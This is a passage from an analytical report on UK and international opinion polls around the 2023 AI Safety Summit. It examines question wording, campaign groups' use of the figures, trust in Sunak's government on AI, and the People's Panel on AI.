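Deltapoll also asked people whom they would trust with overall responsibility for making sure AI is safe. An AI safety institute was the most popular choice in seven of the nine countries, according to the UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which does not name the seven. The institute had some advantages over the other choices, because its name included the word "safety" and it had no past record that people might dislike.

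Unlike Savanta, Deltapoll asked about the two dangers that most concerned the summit's organisers, misuse and loss of control. In nearly all of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about AI being used for cyberattacks, AI helping someone design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. The centre's summary gives no separate British figure for these worries.

Deltapoll's question about extinction used a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed this call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre described the response as "broad agreement", though only 40% of Germans agreed. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at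 least 47% of Germans took neither side. Britons may have been nearly as undecided. In the Public First polling that Dupont published that October, 48% of UK respondents agreed with the same statement, 12% disagreed and 40% did neither.

Britain was also one of six countries where the largest group thought that AI had more risks than benefits. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the largest group thought the opposite. In an ONS survey that year, 28% of respondents in Britain saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits, but the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal. Savanta's respondents, by contrast, more often expected AI to do good than harm. Many people evidently had no firm view of whether AI was good or bad overall, so the wording of the question could change which view was more common.

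### Interviews before the announcement, results the day after

Deltapoll finished its interviews 13 days before Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, so the 62% support could not have been a reaction to his speech. Respondents were judging the idea of an institute from a description of a line or so, and few can have heard of it before. Dupont's paper, which also proposed a government-backed AI safety institute, came out on the last day of interviewing.

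Sunak's institute also had a wider job than the one Deltapoll described to respondents, which was to evaluate whether powerful AI was safe. Sunak said the institute would examine everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review*. The wider job might have made the institute more popular, because many people worried about everyday harms, or less popular among those who didn't want a government body dealing with misinformation.

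On 27 October, the day after the speech, ministers cited the survey's finding that 62% of "Brits surveyed" backed an institute. They did so in a press release mainly about six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that had published their safety policies at the government's request. Ministers did not mention that half of the same sample distrusted technology companies to make their AI safe, although this finding was more relevant to the companies' policies.

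### How much the wording could explain

The government had probably been considering an institute when Deltapoll drew up the questions, so it had an interest in finding support for one, and the wording made support more likely. Respondents heard that testing would "ensure" that AI was safe, but not that testers might be unable to ensure this, so they were in effect approving of tests that worked. A government paper on safety practices, published the same day as the survey, listed safety evaluations among the field's long-standing technical challenges.

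Deltapoll also did not mention what an institute would cost, what else the money could pay for, or what would happen to a model that failed testing. Respondents had little reason to say no, which may partly explain why only 6% disagreed with testing.

The format cannot account for all of the support, though. Deltapoll also asked people whether they agreed that they trusted technology companies, and half of the UK sample disagreed, while 42% agreed. Anyone who agreed with every statement would be among that 42%, which leaves at least 34% of the sample who supported testing without saying they trusted the companies. These people must have been distinguishing between the statements to some extent.

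British respondents were similarly selective in Public First's poll of July 2024. Majorities supported labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for AI companies, limits on technology exports and disclosure of how models work. But a ban on new AI research was the only policy on the list that more people opposed than supported, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). People in Britain seem to approve of most safeguards that a pollster describes to them, unless the safeguard would stop the technology.

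This support may be weakly held. Australia later set up its own AI safety institute, and the philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of it or of the national AI plan, though most responded favourably after being given basic information. The British respondents in October 2023 were in a similar position, except that their institute did not exist yet.

### What a fairer survey would ask

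A fairer survey would give people a reason to oppose the institute as well as a reason to support it, and would state its cost. The institute, now known as AISI, says it receives £66 million per financial year, about £1 per UK resident. That figure wasn't available in October 2023, but a rough estimate would have been enough.

Deltapoll could have asked half the sample its original question, and first told the other half that the institute would cost tens of millions of pounds a year, that the health service could use the money, and that some people thought AI companies should pay for independent tests themselves. The difference between the two halves would have shown how much of the 62% depended on leaving these points out. It might have been small, because £1 a head is not much for protection against a biological attack. Deltapoll could also have asked separately whether a model that failed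 its tests should be kept off the market, even if British users had to wait longer for new products than people elsewhere.

Other pollsters have tried parts of this approach:

- In July 2023, YouGov gave American voters an argument for and an argument against each of several policies, in a survey for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Institute. Dreksler and colleagues report that 65% still wanted companies to show that their models were safe before releasing them. They caution that results like this depend on how persuasive each argument is.
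- Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a survey of 2,774 UK adults in December 2025, asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, one of which was independent oversight. Safety won on all six, by between three to one and seven to one on the four clearest.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used choice tasks in seven countries, so that respondents had to weigh one feature of regulation against another. On average they preferred safety to innovation, and government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for the workplace, policing or the military.

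Public First's July 2024 poll is the main exception, since responsible development won only narrowly when it meant that countries like China might take the lead. Support seems to depend heavily on what people would have to give up. Respondents to Diffusion's survey were fairly willing to give up economic opportunity, while those in Public First's poll were much less willing to let a rival country get ahead.

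Later British surveys suggest that Deltapoll's volunteers were not unusual in wanting outside checks on AI. In autumn 2024, 58% of respondents on NatCen's random probability panel wanted an independent regulator to ensure that AI is used safely. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 74% supported turning the institute into a regulator, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). More people backed this than backed Deltapoll's milder proposal, but ControlAI was campaigning for the change and AI had advanced a long way in the meantime.

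A majority of Britons would therefore probably have supported independent testing in October 2023 even if Deltapoll had mentioned a modest cost. Majority support for the institute, which stood at 62%, is less certain, because a well-chosen objection could have lowered it by 13 points, to below half.

### Whether the comparison between countries holds up

Flattering questions inflate support everywhere, so the differences between countries could still be accurate. This depends on whether the questions inflated support by the same amount in each country:

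measured gap = true gap + (inflation in Britain − inflation in Japan)

As a hypothetical example, if the wording added 15 points to support for testing in both countries, the true gap would be the 17 points that Deltapoll measured. If it added 20 points in Britain and 5 in Japan, the true gap would be only 2 points. An uneven effect is a real concern because survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents favour the middle of an answer scale.

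Dreksler and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Gillespie and colleagues, from October 2022, in which only 13% of Japanese respondents agreed that existing safeguards were enough to make AI safe, compared with 30% in the UK. Japan was the least keen on testing of Deltapoll's nine countries, though one would expect people who doubt the safeguards to be keener. A general reluctance among Japanese respondents to tick "agree" would explain both results. It can't be the full explanation, since Germany, not Japan, came last on the extinction statement.

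In the same 2022 survey, support for a dedicated independent AI regulator was much greater in the UK than in Japan, France or the United States, which supports Britain's position near the top. Britain led Japan in both surveys, although they asked different questions. Its lead over the United States was large in the 2022 survey but negligible in the other.

Comparing percentages from different surveys is riskier still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters agreed with the extinction statement in a YouGov poll of July 2023. Three months later, Deltapoll found no country where more than 56% agreed with the same statement, so its American figure was at least 14 points lower. YouGov polled voters and Deltapoll polled all adults, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Comparing YouGov's 70% with Dupont's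 48% for the UK would therefore wrongly suggest that Americans were far more alarmed than Britons.

Later polling also found Britons wary of AI. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Deltapoll's earlier results only partly fit this pattern. Italians were more positive than Britons, but the French and Germans, like the British, leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits.

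## Two campaigning polls on what the summit should address

Two groups published polls around the time of the summit to support opposite criticisms of Sunak's approach. ControlAI wanted governments to take far stronger action against superhuman AI, while Labour Together wanted them to pay more attention to how technology was already affecting people's jobs and lives.

ControlAI's policy paper for the summit, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), called the focus on frontier AI and extinction "crucial" but objected to the proposed remedies, especially safety policies that companies would write and enforce themselves. Miotti said before the summit that it would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed only voluntary measures, which is more or less what they did. Unlike ControlAI, Labour Together thought the delegates were discussing the wrong subject.

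### What ControlAI asked

YouGov interviewed 2,086 UK adults online on 18 and 19 October, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*, and weighted the answers to represent all adults. The margin of error is about 2.1 points. ControlAI published these results, among others, a week before the summit:

| Policy | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on non-consensual deepfakes (fake images or video of real people) | 86% | 5% |
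| Legal liability for technology companies whose AI causes harm | 79% | Not given |
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Preventing AI from quickly gaining superhuman abilities | 74% | Not given |
| Compulsory registration of large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Limits on AI models that nobody yet understands | 69% | 11% |
| An international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | Not given |
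| Slowing the growth of AI's capabilities | 57% | 24% |

The most popular policy addressed an existing harm, and support for it was 26 points higher than for the treaty. On this evidence, ControlAI's respondents had much the same priorities as Labour Together's.

Slowing AI down had the least support and more than twice as much opposition as any other policy for which ControlAI gave a figure. This is odd, because slowing AI down is the surest way to prevent it from quickly becoming superhuman. At least 17% of the sample backed that aim but not the slowdown. The word "superhuman" may have alarmed people, while "slowing" may have reminded them of medicines or products they would have to wait for.

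More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters alike wanted to prevent a rapid rise to superhuman AI. ControlAI also reported that people's votes in the EU referendum did not strongly predict their views on international rules, but 69% of Leave voters supported the treaty, compared with 60% of Remain voters. If each group contained about 700 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five points, so Leave voters were apparently keener on a new global ban.

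Since overall support was only 60%, those two figures also imply that people who had not voted in the referendum were less likely to support the treaty. If non-voters, Leave voters and Remain voters each made up a third of the sample, about 51% of non-voters supported it. Some non-voters had been too young to vote in 2016.

Only 12% trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. The previous week, 42% of Deltapoll's UK respondents had said they trusted technology companies to ensure that their AI was safe. Trust is unlikely to have fallen by 30 points in days. Deltapoll asked people to agree with a statement about companies, while YouGov asked about the people who run them, whom the public probably trusts less. ControlAI later blurred this difference by writing that 12% trusted "AI companies".

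### One missing word

ControlAI said in its first summary that 74% wanted public policy to prevent AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities. Miotti left out "rapidly" and wrote that 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Campaign for AI Safety (2023) went further, telling supporters in a newsletter before the summit that 74% thought it "crucial" to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities.

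YouGov's question almost certainly included the missing word. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by another campaign group, quotes a very similar American question about "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities". Americans supported this by 70% to 14%, but supported a treaty banning any smarter-than-human AI by only 49% to 20%.

Many people, then, wanted superhuman AI to arrive slowly but did not want to ban it. Support for slowing it exceeded support for a ban by 21 points in the United States and 14 in Britain. In the shortened version, Miotti attributed to 74% of the public a position that about 60% held, according to ControlAI's own figures.

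The 60% figure is also ambiguous, because ControlAI used it both for support for the treaty and for the belief that public policy should "outright prevent" AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities. Two questions could have produced the same figure, or ControlAI may have described one question in two ways. The difference matters because a treaty would also bind China and the United States, and a person could support that while objecting to Britain stopping alone. It is safer to read the figure as support for the treaty. The figure seems fairly reliable, as ControlAI got 60% again in January 2025 when YouGov asked about prohibiting smarter-than-human AI.

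More neutral wording would probably have lowered British support for the treaty somewhat. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, using a more neutral version of a question YouGov had already asked. It found 51% in favour, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. A similar drop of seven to ten points would put British support for the treaty at 50% to 53%, probably still well ahead of the opposition.

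Rethink Priorities also warned about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. ControlAI's question on whether companies should register large training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) seems especially likely to have produced them, since few people outside the industry can have had a view on it. Yet only 18% answered "don't know". ControlAI took this as firm support, but it could equally mean that people hearing of registration for the first time thought it sounded like a sensible precaution.

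### What Labour Together asked

Labour Together found that 82% of voters were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 73% about job losses and 72% about employers using AI to monitor or control people at work. Existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, came fourth. Middleton and Innes did not give its percentage, the polling company, the sample size or the interview dates in their text.

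The missing percentage matters most to Middleton and Innes's argument. From its fourth place, readers can infer only that existential risk concerned no more than 72% of voters. If the figure were 70%, existential risk would be practically level with job losses and workplace monitoring, since each figure would have a margin of error of nearly three points in a sample of 1,000. If it were 30%, Middleton and Innes would have a much better case that Sunak was out of touch.

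Other surveys suggest a figure in between. PauseAI cites a Public First poll in which about half of UK respondents were very or somewhat worried about AI causing human extinction. Labour Together's figure for job losses also looks reasonable, because Savanta found that 70% were worried about employment prospects around the same time.

The list ranks concerns by how many people had them, not by how strongly they felt. If 82% of voters were mildly concerned about misinformation and 50% were terrified of extinction, misinformation would still come top. Middleton and Innes wrote that the public was "more worried" about existing threats, but their figures showed only that more people were worried about them.

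In their own results, answers also varied with what the pollster asked about. Asked about new technologies in general, 53% of people saw more opportunity than risk and 10% saw the reverse. Asked about AI, 46% were more concerned than excited and 11% were more excited than concerned. But 69% supported using AI to help hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, and 65% supported using it to uncover benefit fraud.

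Middleton and Innes concluded that people warm to AI once they consider a particular use. People might likewise have reacted more strongly to a particular danger, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, than to the abstract phrase "existential risk". In nearly every country Deltapoll surveyed, more than half of respondents were worried about dangers described in specific terms.

### How both sets of figures can be true

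A warehouse worker in Doncaster might have seen fake videos on Facebook, have an employer who times every parcel she packs, and expect a robot to take her job. She might also occasionally worry about machines taking over. If Labour Together asked about her concerns, she would rank existential risk fourth. If YouGov then asked whether she would support a treaty banning AI smarter than humans, she would say yes. She would have no use for such AI, and she would still worry about her job if it were banned.

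Many real people must have given answers like hers, because if 82% of the public were concerned about misinformation and 60% supported the treaty, at least 42% must have done both.

In September 2023, Ipsos asked how likely AI was to lead to the extinction of the human race. Only 19% thought it likely, while 54% thought it unlikely, 18% thought it neither likely nor unlikely and 9% did not know. If opinion had not changed much by October, the 60% of the public who supported the treaty included at least 41% who did not think extinction likely and at least 14% who thought it unlikely, both as shares of the whole public.

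It is rational to think a danger unlikely and still want protection from it, as most homeowners do when they insure their houses against fire. PauseAI's list includes a Public First finding that UK respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 9%. A person who believed that could truthfully tell Ipsos that extinction was unlikely and still think a 9% chance of everyone dying justified a treaty.

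Some people may have found the treaty easy to support because they thought the AI it would ban would never exist. Dupont reports that 65% of respondents thought AI much smarter than humans was possible, so about a third did not think so or were unsure.

### Proposals that YouGov did not test

Miotti wrote that ControlAI's proposals had "strong support among the British and American public". There were three of them:

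- Governments would set up a multinational consortium, called MAGIC, as the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.
- Nobody outside the consortium could train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- Companies building smaller but still potentially dangerous models would first have to produce evidence that they were safe.

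None of ControlAI's published results shows support for the first two. The nearest question to MAGIC was about a global watchdog. A watchdog supervises companies, whereas MAGIC would take over their most advanced work, so a respondent could easily want a watchdog but strongly oppose MAGIC.

The computing limit is even further from what people said they supported. Miotti described it as "around the size of ChatGPT", so companies could not have built anything much larger than a chatbot already on the market. Few people who supported banning smarter-than-human AI can have thought this meant stopping at ChatGPT. ControlAI has better evidence for the third proposal, since 71% wanted policy to regulate the creation of AI models as well as their use, and 70% thought the government should be able to prohibit a model's release.

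Miotti also combined British and American results in a way that made British opinion look firmer. The paper's executive summary says, under the heading of British and American support, that 82% preferred slowing AI down, but that figure came from a poll of Americans. The paper never mentions that ControlAI's own poll had put British support at 57%, although the paper's appendix separates the other results by country.

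ControlAI also concluded that neither major party risked alienating a meaningful portion of its voters by regulating AI. The poll is decent evidence that few voters objected to the general idea, but poor evidence of how they would react to a particular law, especially one that withdrew a product they used. The 24% who opposed slowing AI down are a meaningful portion of any electorate. ControlAI also did not show that voters would reward a party for acting. In its poll, 66% agreed that AI was an important issue for public policy, but respondents did not have to rank it against other issues. In YouGov's own survey the following week, only 18% said human survival was the first thing AI brought to mind.

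### Whether voters wanted a different agenda

Middleton and Innes had good evidence that the organisers had left out, or mostly left to others, the harms that concerned the most people. The unions and charities behind the open letter to Sunak made a similar complaint. But Middleton and Innes went too far in claiming that Sunak's approach "avoids what really concerns voters", because a danger it did address ranked fourth among the public's concerns.

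Labour Together also treated a list of worries as a list of subjects for the summit. A person might worry about her employer's monitoring software but see no reason for the Chinese government to discuss it at Bletchley, because Parliament could restrict the software by changing British employment law, whereas no single country can stop a dangerous model being built abroad. This argument is weaker for misinformation, which crosses borders easily, and it may not have occurred to many respondents. Even so, Labour Together needed to ask what the summit should discuss before saying that voters wanted it to discuss something else.

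Much of the dispute was about timing. Middleton and Innes described the delegates as gazing into a "distant horizon". Miotti wrote that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years, or between 2025 and 2028. If those experts were right, extinction was not a distant problem, and a voter who wanted ministers to deal with the most urgent dangers first might have sided with ControlAI. Neither group published results on how soon the public expected such dangers.

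Savanta's poll came closest to showing what people wanted on the agenda, but its list of harms to raise at the summit omitted loss of control over AI and job losses. A better question would have listed those two with misinformation and biological weapons, and asked respondents to divide the summit's two days among the four.

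## Trust in Sunak and his government to handle AI

In the week of the summit, YouGov reported that 14% of people in Britain were confident that "current and future UK governments" could regulate AI effectively, while 18% thought the companies developing AI would do so responsibly. The question about governments did not name Sunak, so it is weaker evidence of trust in him than of trust in government.

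### What YouGov found

YouGov also published the question about governments separately. In its *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023), which gives the answers of 2,805 adults on 26 October, 2% chose the most confident answer and 11% the next, which adds up to 13% rather than 14%. Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, 2.4% and 11.4% would round down to 2% and 11%, but their total of 13.8% would round up to 14%.

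If YouGov listed the remaining answers in its usual order, 43% had "not very much" confidence in governments, 30% had "none at all" and 14% didn't know. Since "not very much" implies a little confidence, some of the 43% might have said "yes" to a simple question about trust. This could be why 38% of Savanta's respondents trusted the government to reduce AI's risks, while 51% did not.

Deltapoll found that 42% of people in the UK trusted technology companies to make their AI safe, 24 points more than YouGov's 18%. Savanta's figure for trust in the government was also 24 points above YouGov's. The exact match is a coincidence, but two such large gaps suggest that YouGov's way of asking produced low figures whatever the question was about.

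People may also not have been thinking of the summit's agenda when they answered. YouGov asked about "the development and use of AI", and 50% of respondents thought first of AI's effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society, while only 18% thought first of the risk to human survival. Someone who doubted that governments could stop employers replacing staff with chatbots would have expressed that doubt in her answer, even if she trusted Sunak to deal with biological weapons.

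Only 16% of respondents were optimistic about AI's impact, while 35% were pessimistic and 35% neutral. Pessimism does not fully explain the low confidence in governments, because YouGov found that 58% of the most optimistic people also lacked confidence in them. In the same group, 50% had confidence in the companies and 45% did not. Many optimists evidently expected AI to turn out well without much help from regulators.

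YouGov's results had hardly changed since May. Sunak had since announced the summit, invited China and argued with members of his own party about it, but none of this seems to have affected people's confidence in the government.

### A question that did not name Sunak

YouGov's question covered "future" governments, and the next one looked likely to be Labour. In YouGov's *Voting Intention* (2023), conducted on the eve and first day of the summit, Labour led the Conservatives by 44% to 23%. Labour supporters could therefore have been expressing confidence in Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition.

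Only 13% of Labour voters had confidence in governments to regulate AI, compared with 17% of Conservative voters, a gap only slightly larger than chance alone could explain. Voters for the two parties differed far more in their opinions of the government in general. In a poll on 28 to 30 October (YouGov, 2023), 29% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019 approved of the government's record, compared with 5% of Labour voters.

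The wording may have hidden some partisan feeling, however. Conservative voters may have rated governments lower because they expected Starmer to win, and Labour voters may have done so because of Sunak. These effects would partly cancel out, leaving a small gap between the two groups.

Naming a politician in a poll question about trust on AI can divide answers sharply by party. In Survation's January 2025 poll for the Autonomy Institute, 62% of people who had voted Labour in 2024 trusted Starmer on AI, compared with 19% of Conservative voters. A question about Sunak in October 2023 would probably have split voters in a similar way, with the parties reversed.

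No poll from that autumn appears to have asked about Sunak personally on AI, or whether he or Starmer would handle it better. Ipsos compared the two men on other subjects in its *Political Monitor October 2023* (2023), where 40% trusted Starmer most to deliver the change Britain needed and 26% trusted Sunak most. Starmer also led, by 35% to 31%, on who would make the more capable prime minister.

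Ipsos also asked which party had the best policies on 11 issues, but AI was not one of them. Labour led by 26 points on housing and 22 on healthcare, while the Conservatives led by 12 on defence. Answers about AI might therefore have depended on which harm people had in mind. People who saw AI as a threat to national security, the harm that most concerned Savanta's respondents, could have leaned towards Sunak, and those worried about jobs towards Starmer.

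Hayward's New Statesman article comes closest to making a claim about the public's view of Sunak's policy. It relies on a Survation poll for Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, in which 71% of people thought technology companies should "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer", and 12% preferred rapid innovation, even if it involved risks.

Respondents said how companies should behave, not how Sunak should regulate them. They could want companies to be careful and still agree with Sunak that Britain should not "rush to regulate". Hayward had a stronger case on the policy Labour announced that morning, which would make companies report to a regulator before training models above a certain capability. A fortnight earlier, 74% of respondents in ControlAI's poll had supported a similar idea, the compulsory registration of large training runs. But the poll didn't link the idea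 to a party, and some Conservatives might have liked it less as a Labour proposal.

### The conversation with Elon Musk

After the summit closed on 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. According to Fortune (2023), Musk told him that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction.

This was an awkward message for Sunak as host. Two days later, *Nearly half of voters fear AI will take their jobs* (Wright, 2023) reported in The Times that 44% of people in a YouGov poll were worried about AI's effect on their jobs, while 22% saw AI as a threat to their career and 13% saw it as an opportunity. The article does not give the interview dates, so these answers can't be treated as a reaction to Musk.

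Several commentators disliked Sunak's interview with Elon Musk. A New Statesman writer who attended called it a "fawning, softball interview" and complained that journalists had to sit at the back and could not ask questions. The New European's *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk* argued that Sunak had been having a good few days until then. The same newspaper's *Sunak’s gruesome interview with Elon Musk demeaned the office of PM* compared the event to Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways.

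Judgements of the summit as a whole were sometimes kinder. Politics.co.uk ran an article headlined *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*.

The public's reaction to the interview is unknown. Eight days later, *Exploring Elon Musk’s favorability across 17 international markets* (Pheby, 2023) mentioned it when presenting YouGov's polling on Musk. On average across the 17 markets, 33% of people had a favourable opinion of him and 37% an unfavourable one. These figures are not specific to Britain, and the question was about Musk in general rather than the interview.

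YouGov's British polling series on Musk cannot show how opinion of him changed around the time Sunak interviewed him, because YouGov (2024) shows no results between July 2023 and August 2024. Even a fall in Musk's popularity would not show what people thought of Sunak for interviewing him.

Sunak's ratings barely changed after the interview, which is the closest available evidence on whether it damaged his reputation. According to YouGov, 22% of people thought he would make a better prime minister than Starmer just before the interview, and 21% thought so on 7 and 8 November. Starmer's share fell by more, from 35% to 32%. If the interview did any harm, it was too small to show up in this poll, perhaps because most voters never watched the interview.

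### Sunak's ratings before and after the summit

Three series of polls covered the weeks before and after the summit. Each month, Ipsos asked about 1,000 people by telephone whether they were satisfied with how Sunak was doing his job. Ipsos' *Political Monitor September 2023* (2023) and Ipsos' *Political Monitor November 2023* (2023) give the results from before and after its October poll. Ipsos also used online interviews to measure how favourably people saw him, in Ipsos' *UK Political Pulse October 2023* (2023) and Ipsos' *Majority of Britons hold unfavourable opinion of Rishi Sunak* (2023). YouGov regularly asked whether people approved of the government's record.

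| Question | Pollster | Fieldwork, 2023 | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with Sunak as prime minister | Ipsos | 6–12 September | 22% | 66% |
| | Ipsos | 11–18 October | 26% | 63% |
| | Ipsos | 1–8 November | 21% | 66% |
| Favourable opinion of Sunak | Ipsos | 27–30 October | 22% | 51% |
| | Ipsos | 24–27 November | 24% | 52% |
| Approve of the government's record | YouGov | 14–16 October | 16% | 65% |
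| | YouGov | 28–30 October | 15% | 67% |
| | YouGov | 11–13 November | 14% | 66% |

Sunak was unpopular before the summit and about equally unpopular afterwards. The largest change was the five-point fall in satisfaction between October and November. The margin of error on that change is about 3.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But September's figure was almost the same as November's, which suggests that Sunak's rating rose briefly in October and then fell back. Ipsos also began the November interviews on the summit's opening day, so some people answered before the summit had finished.

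The polls could have missed a small benefit. If one person in ten had followed the summit closely and a fifth of them had come to approve of the government as a result, approval would have risen by two points. That is less than the margin of error on a change between two of YouGov's polls, which is about 2.4 points. Bad news on other subjects could also have cancelled out such a gain.

In another survey, on 13 and 14 November, Ipsos asked 2,318 adults from its random probability panel directly about leadership (Ipsos, *Political polling*, 2023). Only 22% thought Sunak was a strong leader and 55% thought he was weak, compared with 30% and 37% for Starmer. Even people who had voted Conservative in 2019 were split over Sunak, with 37% considering him strong and 38% weak.

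This survey is a poor guide to the summit's effect because Sunak had reshuffled his cabinet on 13 November. He dismissed the home secretary, Suella Braverman, over her comments about pro-Palestinian protesters (The Independent, *Public says sacking Braverman was right move*) and made former prime minister David Cameron foreign secretary. Ipsos found that 70% thought he was right to remove Braverman, but more people thought he was wrong to appoint Cameron (46%) than right (35%). The reshuffle could therefore have raised or lowered Sunak's rating. However, Ipsos asked about leadership first, so its questions did not remind people of the reshuffle before they rated him.

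YouGov's November poll on the government's record is less vulnerable to this problem because its interviews ended on the day of the reshuffle and many people had probably answered before the news broke.

Sunak became less popular during 2023. In January, 30% of people had a favourable opinion of him and 39% an unfavourable one, compared with 24% and 52% in late November. Keiran Pedley, director of politics at Ipsos, attributed the decline to public concern about the cost of living, the NHS and immigration. In YouGov's mid-December poll, 21% had a favourable opinion of him and 70% an unfavourable one, his worst result since taking office. *UK Prime Minister Sunak's favourability hits all-time low* (Reuters, 2023) reported that his net rating had dropped ten points since late November. The summit is unlikely to have caused that drop, which came weeks later.

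### Whether people doubted AI regulation or this government

The low confidence in AI regulation could just reflect the government's unpopularity. In late October, 15% of people approved of the government's record and 14% had confidence in governments to regulate AI. If people disliked Sunak's government so much that they rated it badly on everything, the 14% figure would be weak evidence of their views on AI.

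In the YouGov poll of 28 to 30 October, more people thought the government was handling terrorism well (47%) than badly (32%). Opinion on defence was almost even, with 38% saying well and 39% badly. Only 12% thought the government was handling the NHS well, and only 10% said the same of immigration. At least 32% of the sample must have thought it was handling terrorism well without approving of its overall record.

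Many people who disliked the government could therefore have expressed confidence in it on AI, but few did. The comparison with terrorism isn't exact, because YouGov asked how well the government was handling terrorism at the time but asked about governments' ability to regulate AI, including in the future. That ability is harder to judge. People had also seen the police and security services deal with terrorism for decades, whereas Britain had barely begun to regulate advanced AI.

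In September, Ipsos found that 60% of people thought the UK government was doing too little to regulate AI, while 64% thought the same of international governments working together and 57% thought so of technology companies. People therefore do not seem to have regarded Sunak's government as unusually inactive. Wanting it to do more does not necessarily imply distrust, since a voter might consider ministers slow but competent.

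One reason for these doubts came up in focus groups that Public First ran for The Times. Martin, a mechanic, said he didn't think anyone could police AI because there were "too many countries, too many different laws". Wright quotes him as expecting Russia, North Korea and America to do as they liked. This objection would apply to any British prime minister, although it is also a good argument for holding an international summit.

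Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of British and American polling, concluded that people trusted neither governments nor technology companies to regulate AI effectively on their own.

Confidence was not much higher after Sunak left office. In Survation's poll, people aged 25 to 34 were the only age group in which those who trusted Starmer on AI outnumbered those who didn't, by 48% to 37%. In November 2025, 13% of people approved of the Labour government's record and 70% disapproved, according to YouGov (2025). Sunak's government had almost the same ratings two years earlier.

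The low trust in 2023 was therefore probably due mostly to doubts about governments in general and the difficulty of controlling AI. Sunak's unpopularity may have reduced trust further, particularly among Labour voters, but trust would still have been low if he had been replaced. A pollster could have measured his effect by asking half of a sample about "Rishi Sunak's government" and the other half about "the UK government".

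Many people preferred not to leave AI safety to ministers. *How do people feel about AI* (2023), an Alan Turing Institute survey of the British public published five months before the summit, found that 62% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations. When asked who should be responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. Sunak's AI Safety Institute could test models, but it was part of the government and had no power to regulate them.

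## The People's Panel on AI and the organised protests

The People's Panel on AI gave its members several days to form a view, whereas pollsters gave people at most a sentence or two of description before asking about the summit. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, recruited 12 people by lottery, brought them to London for the week of the summit and asked for their verdict. The panel attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events separate from the government's summit, and followed the summit itself from a distance.

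### How the panel worked

The Sortition Foundation, which selects citizens by lottery, sent details to a list of people who had signed up to hear about such projects. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, reports that more than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation then drew 12 of them at random in a way that balanced the group. The panel had equal numbers of men and women, aged between 22 and 70, and broadly matched the ethnic mix of the UK. Some members could confidently explain AI and others had never thought about it. All 12 lived in England.

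Some documents mention 11 members because one person evidently dropped out. All 12 joined the introductory call on 25 October, but Davies thanked only 11 by name on 3 November, and later accounts use that number. The bulletins do not explain the departure.

| Date, 2023 | What members did |
|---|---|
| 25 October | Met on Zoom for two hours |
| 31 October | Heard speakers including Nick Clegg of Meta, then discussed what they had heard for an hour |
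| 1 November | Tried ChatGPT, questioned scientists and attended a session on involving the public in AI |
| 2 November | Watched recordings of the session that closed the summit's first day, and questioned four experts, including a government official |
| 3 November | Agreed their recommendations in the morning and presented them in the afternoon |

Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specialises in public deliberation, ran the discussions. The project took six weeks from design to delivery. The company's director, Henrietta Hopkins, had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but Connected by Data (2024) reports that she changed her mind and began using "lightning deliberation" in other work.

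The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was the panel's main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public also contributed, as did the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. Both are in Cambridge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, paid for an independent evaluation. It also had a seat on the panel's advisory group, so the evaluator was working for an organisation that had helped to guide the project. Before the panel had finished, the evaluator called it "an exciting project to watch" in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023).

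### The seven recommendations

Members agreed on seven recommendations, which appear in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023):

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with a role for the global south.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens "at the heart of decision making", with evidence from researchers, companies and civil society.
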